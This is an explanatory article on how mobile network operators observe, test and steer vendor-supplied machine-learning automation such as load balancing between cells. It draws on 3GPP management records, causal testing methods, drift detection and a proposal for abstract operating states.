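# How mobile network operators monitor and steer AI automation whose workings are hidden

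## Automated functions in mobile networks and why vendors hide how they work

Mobile network automation uses software to change a network's settings without a person approving each change. The operator, the company that runs the network and is responsible for its service, usually buys this software from a vendor such as Ericsson or Nokia, often together with the radio equipment. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning (ML), and vendors seldom disclose how it reaches its decisions. The operator is therefore responsible for changes to its network that it can see but cannot fully explain.

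### Cells, handovers and closed loops

A mobile network covers an area with overlapping cells. A cell is the area that one set of antennas and radios serves, and a base station is the equipment at a site that runs one or more cells. Sites commonly have three cells, each facing a different direction. When a phone leaves a cell, or when another cell would serve it better, the network transfers the connection while the call or download continues. Engineers call this a handover.

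Operators judge the result by key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measures of service that software computes from counts kept in the base stations. Examples include the share of handovers that fail and the average download speed in a cell. Each KPI depends on many adjustable settings in each cell, such as transmission power, antenna tilt and the signal levels at which phones change cells. Nobody can tune a whole network by hand. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), an operator now manages equipment from several vendors across millions of cells and service configurations, and receives more alarms in a day than control room staff can meaningfully read.

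Operators therefore use closed loops. A closed loop measures the network, determines whether a setting should change, makes any change needed, and then measures again to check the effect. A household thermostat is a closed loop with one measurement and one switch. A network loop may use dozens of measurements and adjust settings in hundreds of cells, and each adjustment alters the measurements used in the next round.

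### From written rules to trained models

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, began specifying self-organising functions in 2008, with the first release of its fourth-generation standard. Many of the early functions followed written rules. For example, if one cell was more than 80% full and its neighbour less than half full, a function might shift the border between them by one decibel and wait fifteen minutes. An engineer can read such a rule and predict what the function will do. ML functions replace some or all of the rules with a model trained on network data, whose behaviour is encoded in a large set of numbers that no engineer wrote. Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, who led or contributed to 3GPP's work on the subject, place ML in three parts of fifth-generation networks: the management system, the core network that routes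 traffic, and the radio network of base stations. 3GPP first drew up a general way to manage the training of these models in Release 17, then studied more than 40 use cases in Release 18.

Load balancing and handover robustness are two of the four tasks that account for much of the automation in the radio network. Load balancing moves phones from crowded cells to emptier ones. Handover robustness controls when phones change cells. If they change too early, they may bounce back and forth, which engineers call ping-pong, and if they change too late, the call drops. According to RF Essentials' *mmWave & 5G*, radio engineers work out the balance between these two failures cell by cell.

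Coverage and capacity optimisation adjusts antennas and power so that signal reaches the places where people need it. During a winter storm in January 2026, the American operator T-Mobile used its automation to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to its chief technology officer, whose remarks were reported in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). The last task, energy saving, powers down equipment when traffic is low. The Danish operator TDC NET has run an Ericsson energy-saving function on its live network since May 2024. The function cut the energy needed to send a gigabyte by roughly 5% in the part of the network it covered, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*.

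### The running example: balancing load between cells

The later sections use load balancing as their main example because it depends mostly on one number. Suppose cell A is crowded in the early evening and cell B, next to it, is half empty. Phones near the border could use either. An automated load-balancing function can move some of them to B by raising B's cell individual offset (CIO). A base station sets this number, in decibels, for each neighbouring cell, and the higher it is, the sooner phones move to that cell.

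The CIO enters a condition that every phone checks as it measures the cells around it. 3GPP defines the condition, under the name event A3, in its specification TS 38.331, and iTecSpec's *8.1.4 Handover* reproduces the text:

Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

Mn is the phone's measurement of the neighbouring cell, and Mp is its measurement of the serving cell, the one it is using now. Ocn is the neighbour's CIO, and Ocp is the matching offset for the serving cell. Ofn and Ofp are further offsets for the carrier frequencies. Hys, the hysteresis, is a small amount that stops the phone from reacting to every brief change in the signal, and Off is a fixed margin by which the neighbour must exceed the serving cell. RF Wireless World's *5G NR Event A1 A2 A3 A4 A5 A6* gives signal power in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and all the offsets in decibels (dB). Received signals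 are far weaker than a milliwatt, so the readings are negative, and −95 dBm is a stronger signal than −96 dBm.

For example, a phone might receive its serving cell A at −95 dBm and neighbouring cell B at −96 dBm. The hysteresis is 1 dB, the margin is 2 dB, and every offset is zero except B's cell individual offset (CIO).

| CIO for cell B | Neighbour's side (−96 + CIO − 1) | Serving side (−95 + 2) | Result |
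|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | −97 | −93 | The phone stays in A |
| 4 dB | −93 | −93 | The phone stays in A, since equality is not enough |
| 6 dB | −91 | −93 | The phone moves to B |

The condition is met when the CIO exceeds 4 dB. Once it has held for a set time, the phone sends a report to the network, which then prepares the handover. The specification also contains a leaving condition, in which the hysteresis has the opposite sign. In this example, the original condition lapses only if the CIO falls below 2 dB, so between 2 and 4 dB it stays as it was, whether met or unmet.

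Rearranging the formula shows that, with these settings, a phone qualifies to move when B's signal minus A's signal exceeds 3 dB minus the CIO. At a CIO of 0, B has to be more than 3 dB stronger than A. At a CIO of 6, the phone can move even if B is almost 3 dB weaker, which is about half the power. Raising the CIO therefore shifts the border between the cells without changing how either one transmits. The phones that move as a result get a weaker signal but a less crowded cell, and whether they benefit depends on how crowded A was.

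The risk of ping-ponging limits how far the CIOs can be raised. Cell B has its own CIO for cell A, which governs handovers back to A. If both cells use the same hysteresis and margin as above and the two CIOs add up to more than 6 dB, phones within a certain band of signal levels qualify to leave whichever cell they are in and can ping-pong between the two. A function that measures only load could cause this while its own target improves.

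3GPP uses the same task to illustrate what an operator needs from an automated function. Its Release 18 study, published by the European standards body ETSI (2024), lists the amount of traffic and the number of users as examples of the model's context, meaning the conditions under which it decides which CIO values to use. The study names two actions for the operator, setting the maximum CIO and deactivating the function, and mentions elsewhere that the operator may also change the function's inputs.

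The standards call the two sides of this relationship the producer and the consumer. The producer offers a management service, such as reading a function's status or changing its limits, and the consumer uses it. For load balancing, the producer is typically the vendor's software and the consumer is the operator or a system that acts for the operator. The terms describe roles at an interface, so an operator that writes its own load-balancing function also runs the producer. The standards use the term "inference function" for the part that runs the model and outputs CIO values.

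The division of roles matters because the producer can update a model without a request from the consumer. According to ETSI, a producer may detect that a model's performance has dropped below a threshold, retrain it and put the new version into service. The proposed solution is to send the consumer a notification with the new version number and the time of the update. From this, the operator would learn that the load-balancing model had changed, but not how the new version differs from the old one.

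### How far automation had come by late 2026

The industry usually measures automation on a scale from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. It has six levels, from Level 0, where people do everything by hand, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. The scale rates five things: awareness of what is happening, analysis of the cause, the decision, its execution, and the intent, which is the statement of the result the operator wants. At Level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News, the system handles the first four itself and shares the intent with people. A Level 4 load balancer would therefore pick and apply its own CIO values, while a person would still set the objective, such as keeping every cell below a certain load.

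A Level 4 certificate applies to only one kind of task in one part of a network, which is easy to miss in operators' announcements. For example, the Malaysian operator DNB obtained Level 4 validation for fault management in its radio network, in three of the five fault categories that TM Forum assesses, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). DNB says those three categories account for 98% of its day-to-day incidents, so the limited scope may matter little in practice. Telefónica, which operates in Spain, Germany and Brazil among other countries, finished 2025 with 12 use cases at Level 4 but still planned for an average level of 3.75 across its networks by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026).

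Progress has been quick when measured by certifications. TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, told a conference in Bangkok in November 2026 that Level 4 certifications had risen within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20 operators, with 87% of them in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026).

Automation of whole networks has been slow. TM Forum's March 2026 report placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, compared with 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network's summary of the report also cited an Accenture study that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. The two results are hard to reconcile, though how companies rate themselves may explain part of the difference. Operators assess themselves with TM Forum's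 evaluation tool, and TM Forum has found the tool's criteria too subjective. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports that 45 operators have used it since 2024. The certificates are firmer evidence because an outside panel assesses them, but they cover only the tasks that operators chose to submit.

For most operators, then, automation that decides and acts alone was still confined to selected tasks in late 2026. According to TM Forum, 81% of operators aim to reach Level 4 or above by 2030. TM Forum (2026) surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 operators and found that 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. The question covered operators' AI in general, so the figures are only a rough guide to functions like load balancing.

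### Why operators work without the internals

3GPP's study gives three reasons why an operator usually runs an ML model by following its manual, without knowing how the model makes decisions. The network contains too many models for anyone to follow each one. The internals are more detailed than the operator needs. Vendors also have an interest in keeping secret how their automation products work.

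The number of models and the amount of detail explain why an operator would not want to study everything, but only the vendor's commercial interest explains why the operator's engineers should be unable to examine one particular model after cell A performs badly one evening. That interest is also the reason least likely to go away, because better tools could help an operator cope with many models and much detail, but a vendor that sells automation will still have competitors.

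The passage comes from a proposal by the vendor Nokia, *pCR 28.908 Use case on entity-agnostic AI/ML behavior* (2022). In the rationale, addressed to the other members of the working group, Nokia wrote that the operator usually "does not know" the details of the internal decision-making. In the text it proposed for the study itself, Nokia wrote that the operator "does not need to know" them. This second wording, which the published study kept, is a judgement about what operators require rather than a description of their situation. Nokia may only have meant to tidy the sentence, and it insisted in the same proposal that operators must understand a function's overall behaviour and be able to correct it. Still, an operator might disagree that it doesn't need the details if its load balancer has just caused a wave of dropped calls.

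Security is another argument for hiding how models work. Yao and colleagues warn that if an operator loaded one vendor's model into another vendor's function, this could expose proprietary details of the model and its algorithm, put both the model and the function at risk, and let others re-engineer the model. 3GPP responded by defining a more abstract object around the model, which an operator can manage as a unit without opening it. The concern is reasonable, though the three authors work for Intel, NEC and Nokia, which are suppliers in this market. It also applies more directly to sharing a model with a competitor than to showing parts of it to the operator that already runs it.

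Some operators avoid the problem by writing their own software. The Vietnamese operator Viettel obtained Level 4 certificates in late 2026 for coverage and energy functions that its own engineers had developed. According to VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* (2026), Viettel said this gave it control over the algorithms and data. By the company's own comparison, its coverage system cost less than a tenth as much as an equivalent from an international supplier. Few operators have engineering staff on that scale, and owning a trained model doesn't guarantee that even Viettel understands how it works.

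Most operators will keep buying automated functions, and these will often be hidden functions, whose inputs, outputs and settings the operator may see but whose internal workings it cannot. In the load-balancing example, the operator can see that traffic in cell A rose at six o'clock and that the CIO for cell B went from 0 to 6 dB, but not why the function chose 6 dB when 5 dB would also have moved the phone. 3GPP's study proposes to narrow this gap with a short list of operating states and actions that both sides understand, though the model itself would remain hidden.

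Engineers call it black-box access when an operator can observe a function's inputs and outputs and change the settings the vendor provides. Fuller access would also include some of the function's internals, from a description of the training data to the model itself.

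## What an operator can observe of a hidden function

An operator with black-box access has to judge a hidden function by its records. 3GPP's specification for managing ML, TS 28.105, lists the records that a producer offers. ETSI's *TS 128 105* (2025) is the European edition of the Release 19 text. The records show what the function did and when, but the operator has to make its own comparisons to work out whether the function helped.

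### The records an operator can ask for

To conform to the 3GPP specification, a producer must meet requirements worded with "shall" but can skip recommendations worded with "should". The specification also contains a data model, which defines the fields in each report and does not always agree with these requirements and recommendations.

| Record | Wording | What the data model provides |
|---|---|---|
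| Inference outputs, such as a new CIO value | shall | Mandatory fields for the result and its time |
| Actions executed because of an output | shall | No field in the inference report |
| Performance evaluation of an output | shall | An optional score |
| Declared capabilities | shall | A mandatory name for the type of task, with further details optional |
| History of outputs and their contexts | should | Outputs with time stamps, but no field for traffic or number of users |
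| Models that may be degrading a KPI | should | An optional list of KPIs that an output may affect |

The missing field for executed actions is a problem because an action can differ from the output. ETSI says a consumer might not act on an output because of, for example, low confidence in it or a possible conflict with another action. In the load-balancing example, the function might output a CIO of 6 dB for cell B while the operator's ceiling holds the setting at 4 dB. Anyone judging the function by its outputs alone would then be assessing a setting that never took effect. The operator can usually find the actual value in the base station's configuration log.

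Contexts have a similar gap. The specification lists network conditions, traffic, time of day and weather as examples, but the data type for a context holds only references to the entities that use the model and to those that supply its data. An operator would learn from the report that the CIO rose at six o'clock, but would have to check its own counters to see how full the two cells were. Those counters often cover 15 minutes at a time, and the function may have reacted to something briefer.

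*Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing network settings from operating data. The method uses a more useful log, which stores the action, the context and a KPI-based score for every node and time window. To build the same log for a hidden function, an operator would join the vendor's inference report, the configuration log and the KPI counters by time and cell. One row might show cell A 88% full and cell B 45% full at 18:00, an output of 6 dB, an applied value of 4 dB, and the download speeds in both cells over the next 15 minutes.

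The specification also lets the operator choose among the performance measurements that the producer supports, set how often the producer evaluates a model, and send back a rating of how well an output met the operator's expectations. The specification binds only vendors that claim conformance, so an operator that depends on these records, especially the "should" items, would do well to write them into the purchase contract.

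### What the function declares about itself

A producer also has to report what each model is able to do. For a model that makes decisions, ETSI defines the report as a triplet: the objects that the model controls, the parameters it changes on them, and the metrics it tries to improve. Filled in for the load balancer, the triplet might be:

- **Objects:** cells A and B, and the neighbour relations between them
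- **Parameters:** the CIO for each neighbour
- **Metrics:** the share of radio resources in use in each cell, and download speed per user

A model that only analyses the network has a shorter declaration, which lists the objects and characteristics it analyses. If the vendor had split the load balancer into a forecaster and a decision-maker, the forecaster's declaration would list cells and their load, but no parameters.

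The triplet is most useful for narrowing a search. If the antenna tilt of cell A changes overnight, this load balancer shouldn't be the cause, because tilt isn't among its parameters. The operator can also use the list of metrics above to see what to watch separately. Failed handovers aren't on it, so they may rise while the function evens out the load.

Still, the triplet is the vendor's own description. It gives no range for the CIO and no rule for trading one metric against another. A vendor can supply even less, because the data model requires only the type of inference, such as load balancing, and puts the remaining details in an optional list. An operator can at least check the declared parameters against its configuration log. If the log shows the function changing an undeclared parameter, such as the hysteresis, the declaration is incomplete.

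### Accuracy, quality of the action and effect

An operator reading these records can easily confuse the accuracy of a prediction, the quality of an action and the effect of that action. Accuracy is how closely a model's prediction matches what happened. Quality is how good the chosen setting was compared with the other settings available at that moment. Effect is the difference the setting made to the network.

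Suppose, with invented numbers, that the load balancer correctly predicts at 17:45 that cell A will be 90% full at 18:00. It then raises the CIO for cell B to 8 dB and correspondingly lowers the offset for moves back to A. Phones now move to B even when its signal is almost 5 dB weaker than A's, or about a third of the power. A phone with a weak signal needs more of a cell's radio resources to receive the same data. Moving these phones therefore frees 25 percentage points of A's capacity but takes up 50 points of B's, which goes from 45% to 95% full.

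Although the forecast was perfect, the setting was harmful. With the same forecast, a CIO of 4 dB would have been better, as it might have left A at 80% and B at 60%. Cell A's KPIs improve in either case, so an operator that looks only at the cell with the original problem would see a success. A setting's effect also does not always reflect its quality. A sensible setting can have a bad effect if a football match next to cell B ends ten minutes later, and a poor one may do no harm on a quiet evening.

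The performance score in the 3GPP data model mostly concerns accuracy. It runs from 0 to 100, and ETSI's example metrics are accuracy for numerical predictions and the F1 score for classification. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that were right with the share of real cases it found. A load forecast can be compared with the load measured later, but there is no correct value to compare a CIO of 6 dB with. It's therefore unclear what a score of 97 would mean for a CIO, and the specification leaves the choice of metric open. Decisions can also have an optional confidence score, but the specification gives no method for computing it. The producer calculates these scores, so for a purchased function, the vendor's software evaluates its own performance.

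Even a forecast's accuracy is hard to measure once the function acts on it. If the model predicts that cell A will be 90% full and the function then moves phones to cell B, A may end up at 65%, and comparing the two figures would show an error of 25 percentage points. An operator can avoid this by scoring only periods when the function left the settings alone, or by comparing the forecast and actual data volume for A and B combined, which handovers between them change much less.

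### Whether the function caused a change in a KPI

Correlations in the log do not reliably show the effect of changing the CIO. The function raises the CIO when cell A is crowded, which is also when download speeds are low, so high CIO values will coincide with low speeds even if every increase helped. Crowding is a confounder because it influences both the setting and the KPI.

*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), which studies conflicts between automation apps in the radio network, adjusts for confounders to estimate the average treatment effect, which is how much a KPI would change on average if someone raised a setting by one unit. For load balancing, an operator would compare evenings when cell A was equally full but the CIO was different. This is difficult with a hidden function because it may set nearly the same CIO whenever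 the load is the same, which leaves nothing to compare. It may also respond to inputs that the operator doesn't know about and therefore can't adjust for.

An operator can get firmer evidence by switching the function on in some cells and leaving it off in others. The usual calculation is difference-in-differences. In the invented example below, an operator turns the load balancer on in 40 cells and keeps it off in 40 others with similar traffic and equipment. The KPI is average download speed in the busy hour, in megabits per second.

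| Group (invented numbers) | Four weeks before | Four weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cells with the function on | 20.0 | 23.0 | +3.0 |
| 40 matched cells with it off | 21.0 | 22.5 | +1.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1.5 |

A before-and-after comparison would give an effect of 3.0, but speeds also rose by 1.5 where the function was off, perhaps because a school holiday reduced traffic everywhere. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 0.5, because the cells with the function started out slower. Difference-in-differences corrects for both problems by subtracting the rise in the cells without the function from the rise in the cells with it, which gives 1.5.

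The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the function. A constant gap between them, like the one between 20.0 and 21.0 in the table, does not distort the result. *RANalyzer* (2026), a system for evaluating new versions of radio network software, rejects the method for wireless tests, arguing that it needs identical conditions in both groups and that radio conditions vary. This somewhat overstates the requirement, because conditions only have to change alike, but the objection does apply if, say, a new office block opens beside the control cells in week five. To check the assumption, an operator can run the same calculation on two periods before the launch, when the function was off everywhere. The result should be close to zero.

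### When the load lands in a control cell

Load balancing invalidates the comparison in a more basic way, because its purpose is to move phones into other cells. If some of those are control cells, the function affects the group that is meant to operate without it.

The numbers in the table above can illustrate this. Suppose speeds would have risen by 2.25 in both groups without the function, but the function pushed phones out of its own cells and into the control cells, which added 0.75 to the first group and took 0.75 from the second. The changes are still +3.0 and +1.5, so the calculation still gives +1.5. But if both groups serve the same number of users, the network as a whole has gained nothing. Careful matching can make the problem worse, because the cell most similar to A is often a neighbour of A.

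An operator could choose control cells further away and exclude the ring of cells in between from the comparison. *Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference* (2025) instead compares treated units with untreated units that have the same exposure to treatment from their neighbours, and reweights the untreated units to make the groups comparable. For cells, exposure might mean the share of neighbours with the function on. This method separates a cell's own gain from the effect of its neighbours, but the analyst must define exposure in advance, and an operator that wants the total effect must still add the losses in neighbouring cells.

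Switching whole clusters is simpler to explain and, for this task, probably more convincing. It works as follows:

1. The operator groups cells into clusters so that most handovers stay inside a cluster.
2. For each cluster, it draws at random the days on which the function will be on.
3. It discards the first hours after each switch, while phones and settings are still adjusting.
4. It computes the KPI over all users in the cluster, including those in cells that received extra load.
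5. It compares the days with the function on with the days with it off.

In the invented case where the function only moves congestion, a cluster with equal numbers of both kinds of cell would average 22.75 on days with the function off, because one half would average 22.25 and the other 23.25. On days with it on, the halves would average 23.0 and 22.5, so the cluster would still average 22.75. The apparent gain disappears because the cells that improve and the cells that get worse are now averaged together.

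Other industries also switch a treatment on and off by time period, a design commonly called a switchback test. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) cites a 2018 account of such tests by the delivery company DoorDash. *Online Causal Configuration* includes a pause like the one in step 3. In each round, the operator sets one configuration, lets the fast automation settle for a fixed number of steps, and then starts recording.

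The 3GPP data model partly supports this schedule through an optional activation scope, which can be a list of cells, a list of time windows or an area. The operator can use only one of these at a time, so activating the function in particular clusters on particular days would probably require rewriting the setting at each switch. Switching daily for four weeks would give each cluster about 14 days with the function on and 14 with it off, or fewer if the pauses are long. The design is also less suitable for functions that learn as they run. If the load balancer needs a week of uninterrupted operation to adapt, running it on alternate days will understate what it can do.

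*BLINC* (2026) learns a causal model, in the form of a Bayesian network, that links configuration parameters to KPIs. It attaches an uncertainty to each change it recommends. Its developers tested the reconfigurations on a real private 5G network, which gives stronger evidence than a simulation would. However, a private network, such as one on a factory site, usually has far fewer cells and steadier traffic than a public one, so the results may not carry over to the evening rush in cell A.

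### Detecting drift from outside

A function that passed such a test in March may no longer work well in October, because the network changes and a model trained on older data fits it less and less. Engineers call this drift. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) lists shifts in demand, events that attract crowds and changes to the infrastructure among the causes. A study of several hundred fourth-generation base stations found drift in three categories of KPI, according to *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025).

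Different kinds of drift look different from outside the model. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) distinguishes a change in a model's inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a new housing estate beside cell A brings more traffic than the model saw in training, the inputs have changed, and the operator can see this in its own counters. If the local stadium moves its matches from the afternoon to the evening, a normal-looking load at 17:00 may be followed by a much higher load at 18:00 than before. The operator would detect this change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

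*Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) uses a hypothesis test on forecast errors to make this comparison. An operator could adapt the test to a hidden load balancer if the balancer outputs its load forecasts. The numbers here are invented.

1. **Record a stable period.** Over four weeks in which the function worked well, the forecast for cell A in busy hours is off by 4.0 percentage points of load on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0.
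2. **Take a recent window.** Over the latest 25 busy hours, the average error is 5.2 points.
3. **Work out how unusual that is.** The average of 25 errors should vary with a standard deviation of 2.0 divided by the square root of 25, which is 0.4. The recent average is 1.2 points too high, or 3.0 of these units.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** If the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of tests, the threshold is about 2.3 units. The result is above it, so the test reports drift.
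5. **Look for the cause.** The operator checks whether the model version changed, which is a mandatory field in the 3GPP data model, and whether anyone altered the cells. If neither explains the rise, it can ask for an update of the model.

The original method runs inside the forecasting system, where an alarm makes the model update itself more aggressively. When an operator runs the same test from outside, the result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because the test treats the 25 errors as independent. A forecast that is wrong at 18:00 will often be wrong at 19:00 for the same reason. If the 25 hours carry only as much information as nine independent ones, the result falls from 3.0 to 1.8 units and the test raises no alarm. A 1% false-alarm rate across 1,000 cells also means about ten false alarms in every round of tests.

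Pooling the cells would reduce the false alarms but could hide local drift. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation* points out that drift can affect a few cells or one travel corridor while the overall distribution looks stable. If the error doubled from 4 to 8 points in ten cells out of 1,000, the network-wide average would rise only to 4.04. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment* describes the general trade-off between retraining needlessly and leaving a degraded model in service for long. Testing small groups of similar cells is a reasonable compromise.

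Many hidden functions will output only settings, with no forecast to check, but the operator can watch their inputs instead. *A Representation Learning Approach* proposes a detector, ALERT, that condenses the inputs into a learned representation, tests it for change and assesses the utility of the result. The paper compares ALERT with ten standard methods on two tasks, locating devices from their radio signals and finding faulty links, neither of which is close to load balancing. A change in inputs is also only a warning, because a model may handle traffic it hasn't seen before. An operator that receives a warning could repeat the cluster test in the affected area before asking for retraining.

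According to ETSI, the operator can also influence when a producer retrains a model on its own initiative, by asking the producer to monitor chosen measurements against thresholds and base the decision on them. Release 20 may add more. Nokia and CATT's *Add new use case and requirements for ML Model Monitoring and Update* proposes letting the consumer drive monitoring and updates. Nokia's *Use case and Requirements for Input Data Drift Monitoring for AIML Inference* (2026) would add input monitoring. Both are proposals for a study, which comes before any binding text.

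### Finding which of several models degrades a KPI

A load balancer, an energy-saving function and a handover function may all act on the same cell at once. If the cell's download speed falls, the operator needs to know which function to investigate. According to Release 19, the management system "should" let an authorised consumer identify the models that may be causing the degradation.

Samsung and AT&T proposed in *Managing ML models in use in a live network* (2024) that each inference report list the effects its output might have on the network. The operator could check this list before acting on the output, and again later if a KPI got worse. The published data model includes the list as an optional field, with the cells, times or area affected and the names of the KPIs.

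The list identifies models that may have caused a problem but does not rank them. A follow-up draft in 3GPP also had a field for the expected value of the affected KPI, which would have let an operator compare a predicted fall in speed with the real one. Version 19.3.0 has only the KPI's name, and its definitions are inconsistent about whether the list covers only KPIs that may get worse or also those that may improve. The specification also does not set out how a producer should work out the likely effects, how large an effect must be to be listed, or what an operator should conclude when the same KPI is listed for two models.

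The last case may have no simple answer. Suppose the operator tries every combination of the load balancer and the energy-saving function in one cluster. The speeds, in megabits per second, are again invented.

| | Energy saving off | Energy saving on |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer off | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| Load balancer on | 21.0 | 17.0 |

From a baseline of 20.0, the load balancer alone raises the speed by 1.0 and the energy-saving function alone lowers it by 0.5, so together they should give 20.5. The actual figure is 17.0, perhaps because the energy-saving function powers down part of cell B just as the load balancer sends phones there. Switching off either function would raise the speed, yet each vendor could test its own product alone and show that it does little or no harm. Testing every combination of functions would reveal the conflict, but the number of combinations doubles with each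 added function, so four functions need 16 tests. With that many, an operator would probably test only the pairs whose reports list the same KPI in the same cells.

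## Describing behaviour as a short list of states and actions

The records and comparisons described so far show what a hidden function has already done. Operators also need to know what the function will do under conditions they can name in advance, such as a football match or a failed cell, and to change that behaviour where they disagree with it. In 2022, 3GPP studied a table that would let them do both. Each row would pair an abstract state (an operating condition that vendor and operator both understand) with the actions available in that state.

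### What the proposal required

Nokia brought the use case "Monitoring and control of AI/ML behavior" to 3GPP's working group on network management in August 2022. The group accepted it that month and added a technical solution in November, according to the change history of the study that ETSI (2024) published. The study argues that an operator has to be able to relate its own settings to what the model does under given conditions. Its load-balancing example, mentioned earlier, sets the two side by side in a single row:

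| The model's context | Example of the model's decisions | The operator's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of traffic, number of users, etc. | Select CIO values | Set the maximum CIO values; deactivate load balancing |

The row lists the model's inputs and outputs but not how the outputs depend on the inputs. An operator reading it would learn that the CIO for cell B depends on traffic, but not whether it rises when cell A is 60% or 90% full. The operator therefore can't tell how often a 4 dB maximum would limit the function.

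The study therefore sets two requirements. The management system should be able to tell an authorised consumer, such as the operator, how a model behaves without exposing its internals, and it should let that consumer configure the behaviour. Both are "model agnostic", so the same interface should work for any kind of model.

The second requirement asks for configuration in a manner "that does need to expose its internal characteristics", but the rest of the use case makes it clear that the word "not" is missing. The error was already in Nokia's draft, and it remained after a revision changed "shall" to "should" in the same sentence.

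Other changes to the wording weakened the operator's position. Nokia's draft had the operator "instruct" a function to behave as the operator prefers. In the published text, the operator has to "customise" the model, which, according to the study, could lead to a redesign or retraining. An operator whose load balancer is dropping calls would want to instruct it, because an instruction could take effect the same evening, while retraining depends on the vendor and could take much longer.

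### How the table would work

The proposed solution adds one object, with the suggested name abstractBehavior, to the ML model or to the inference function that runs it. The object holds two lists, one of candidate states and one of applied states. In use, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The vendor fills in the candidate states. Each has an identifier, a description that a person can read and a list of possible actions.
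2. The operator reads the candidates through the management interface.
3. For each state it cares about, the operator selects from the possible actions.
4. The operator's selections go into the list of applied states as pairs, each consisting of a state's identifier and an action's identifier.
5. While the function runs, it works out which state the network is in and follows the action paired with that state.

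The study specifies the data for the first four steps. It only implies the fifth, on which all the others depend.

The study illustrates this with a self-driving car that has two abstract states. In normal operation, a person gives the car a destination and lets it drive there without intervening. In unusual circumstances, such as an accident ahead or a power line hanging into the street, the person may order a sudden stop or turn. The person has to learn only these two states, even though the car's software may distinguish thousands of road situations.

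According to ETSI, the right number of states depends on the use case but is generally small, and the study suggests numbering them from 0 to 16 or from 0 to 63. If a simple load balancer distinguishes ten levels of load in cell A, ten in cell B, ten levels for the number of users and 24 hours of the day, it has 10 × 10 × 10 × 24 = 24,000 contexts. With four states, an operator would review four rows instead of 24,000, with each row covering 6,000 contexts on average.

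Two omissions limit what the operator would learn from the table. The object has no field for the function's current state, so an operator could set a rule for stadium events without ever seeing whether the function had recognised one. It also has no field for the boundary of a state, so a vendor could write "load above 85%" in the description or just "high load".

The study also leaves unclear whether selecting an action means commanding it or permitting it. The actions in the car example are commands, but for a network function, selecting from the vendor's list could equally mean giving permission. A command to set the CIO to 6 dB fixes the value, whereas permission to go up to 6 dB lets the function keep it at 0.

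### Four states for the load balancer

The study contains no completed table for load balancing, so the one below is invented. It treats the actions as permissions. "Freeze" keeps every CIO at its current value, and "reset" returns every CIO to 0 dB.

| State | Vendor's description | Possible actions | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All cells work and load is in its usual range for the hour | Up to 3 dB; up to 6 dB; freeze | Up to 3 dB |
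| Stadium event | Load in at least one cell is far above usual for the hour | Up to 3 dB; up to 6 dB; freeze | Up to 6 dB |
| Neighbour cell down | A cell bordering A or B is out of service | Up to 3 dB; freeze; reset | Reset |
| Emergency | The authorities have declared an emergency in the area | Freeze; reset | Freeze |

The phone from the first example moves to B only if the CIO exceeds 4 dB. On a normal evening the ceiling of 3 dB therefore keeps it in A. During a match the function may move it to B.

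When a neighbouring cell fails, A and B have to serve phones at the far edge of its area, where signals are already weak. A reset stops the load balancer from pushing those phones towards a cell they receive even less well. But it also causes a burst of handovers, which is a reason to prefer a freeze in an emergency, when many people may be calling for help at once.

An operator could achieve part of this with a single maximum CIO, the setting in the study's example, but that maximum has to suit every evening of the year. With the table, the operator can be stricter on ordinary evenings than during matches, provided the function recognises matches correctly.

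### The earlier version in Nokia's patents

Nokia's researchers had been working on abstract states for years before the proposal. Stephen Mwanje, then at the company's research arm, Nokia Bell Labs, is an inventor on two of the relevant patent filings. Mwanje's conference slides, *Towards Cognitive Autonomous Networks in 5G*, describe older automation as fixed rules that map KPIs to actions and cannot adapt to "infinitely many contexts". A Nokia staff profile, *Stephen Mwanje*, says Mwanje drives the standardisation of AI/ML management interfaces in the same 3GPP working group, so the patents and the proposal are likely linked.

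The basic design is in a patent that Nokia filed in 2016. Mwanje, Mannweiler and Schmelz (2022), in *Method and apparatus for providing cognitive functions and facilitating management*, divide an automated function into five parts:

- An objectives manager turns the operator's goals into KPI targets with weights or priorities.
- An abstraction engine turns measurements and other network data into states.
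- A configuration engine defines which settings are "legal" in each context.
- A decision engine picks one of the legal settings for the current state.
- A coordination engine learns how one function's decisions affect other functions.

In its simplest form, the configuration engine removes some settings from a fixed list. For the load balancer, it might remove all CIO values above 3 dB on a normal evening. This matters more for a function that learns while it runs because, in the patent, such a function is expected to try new settings to find out how good they are. The list of allowed settings then also limits the experiments it can run on paying customers.

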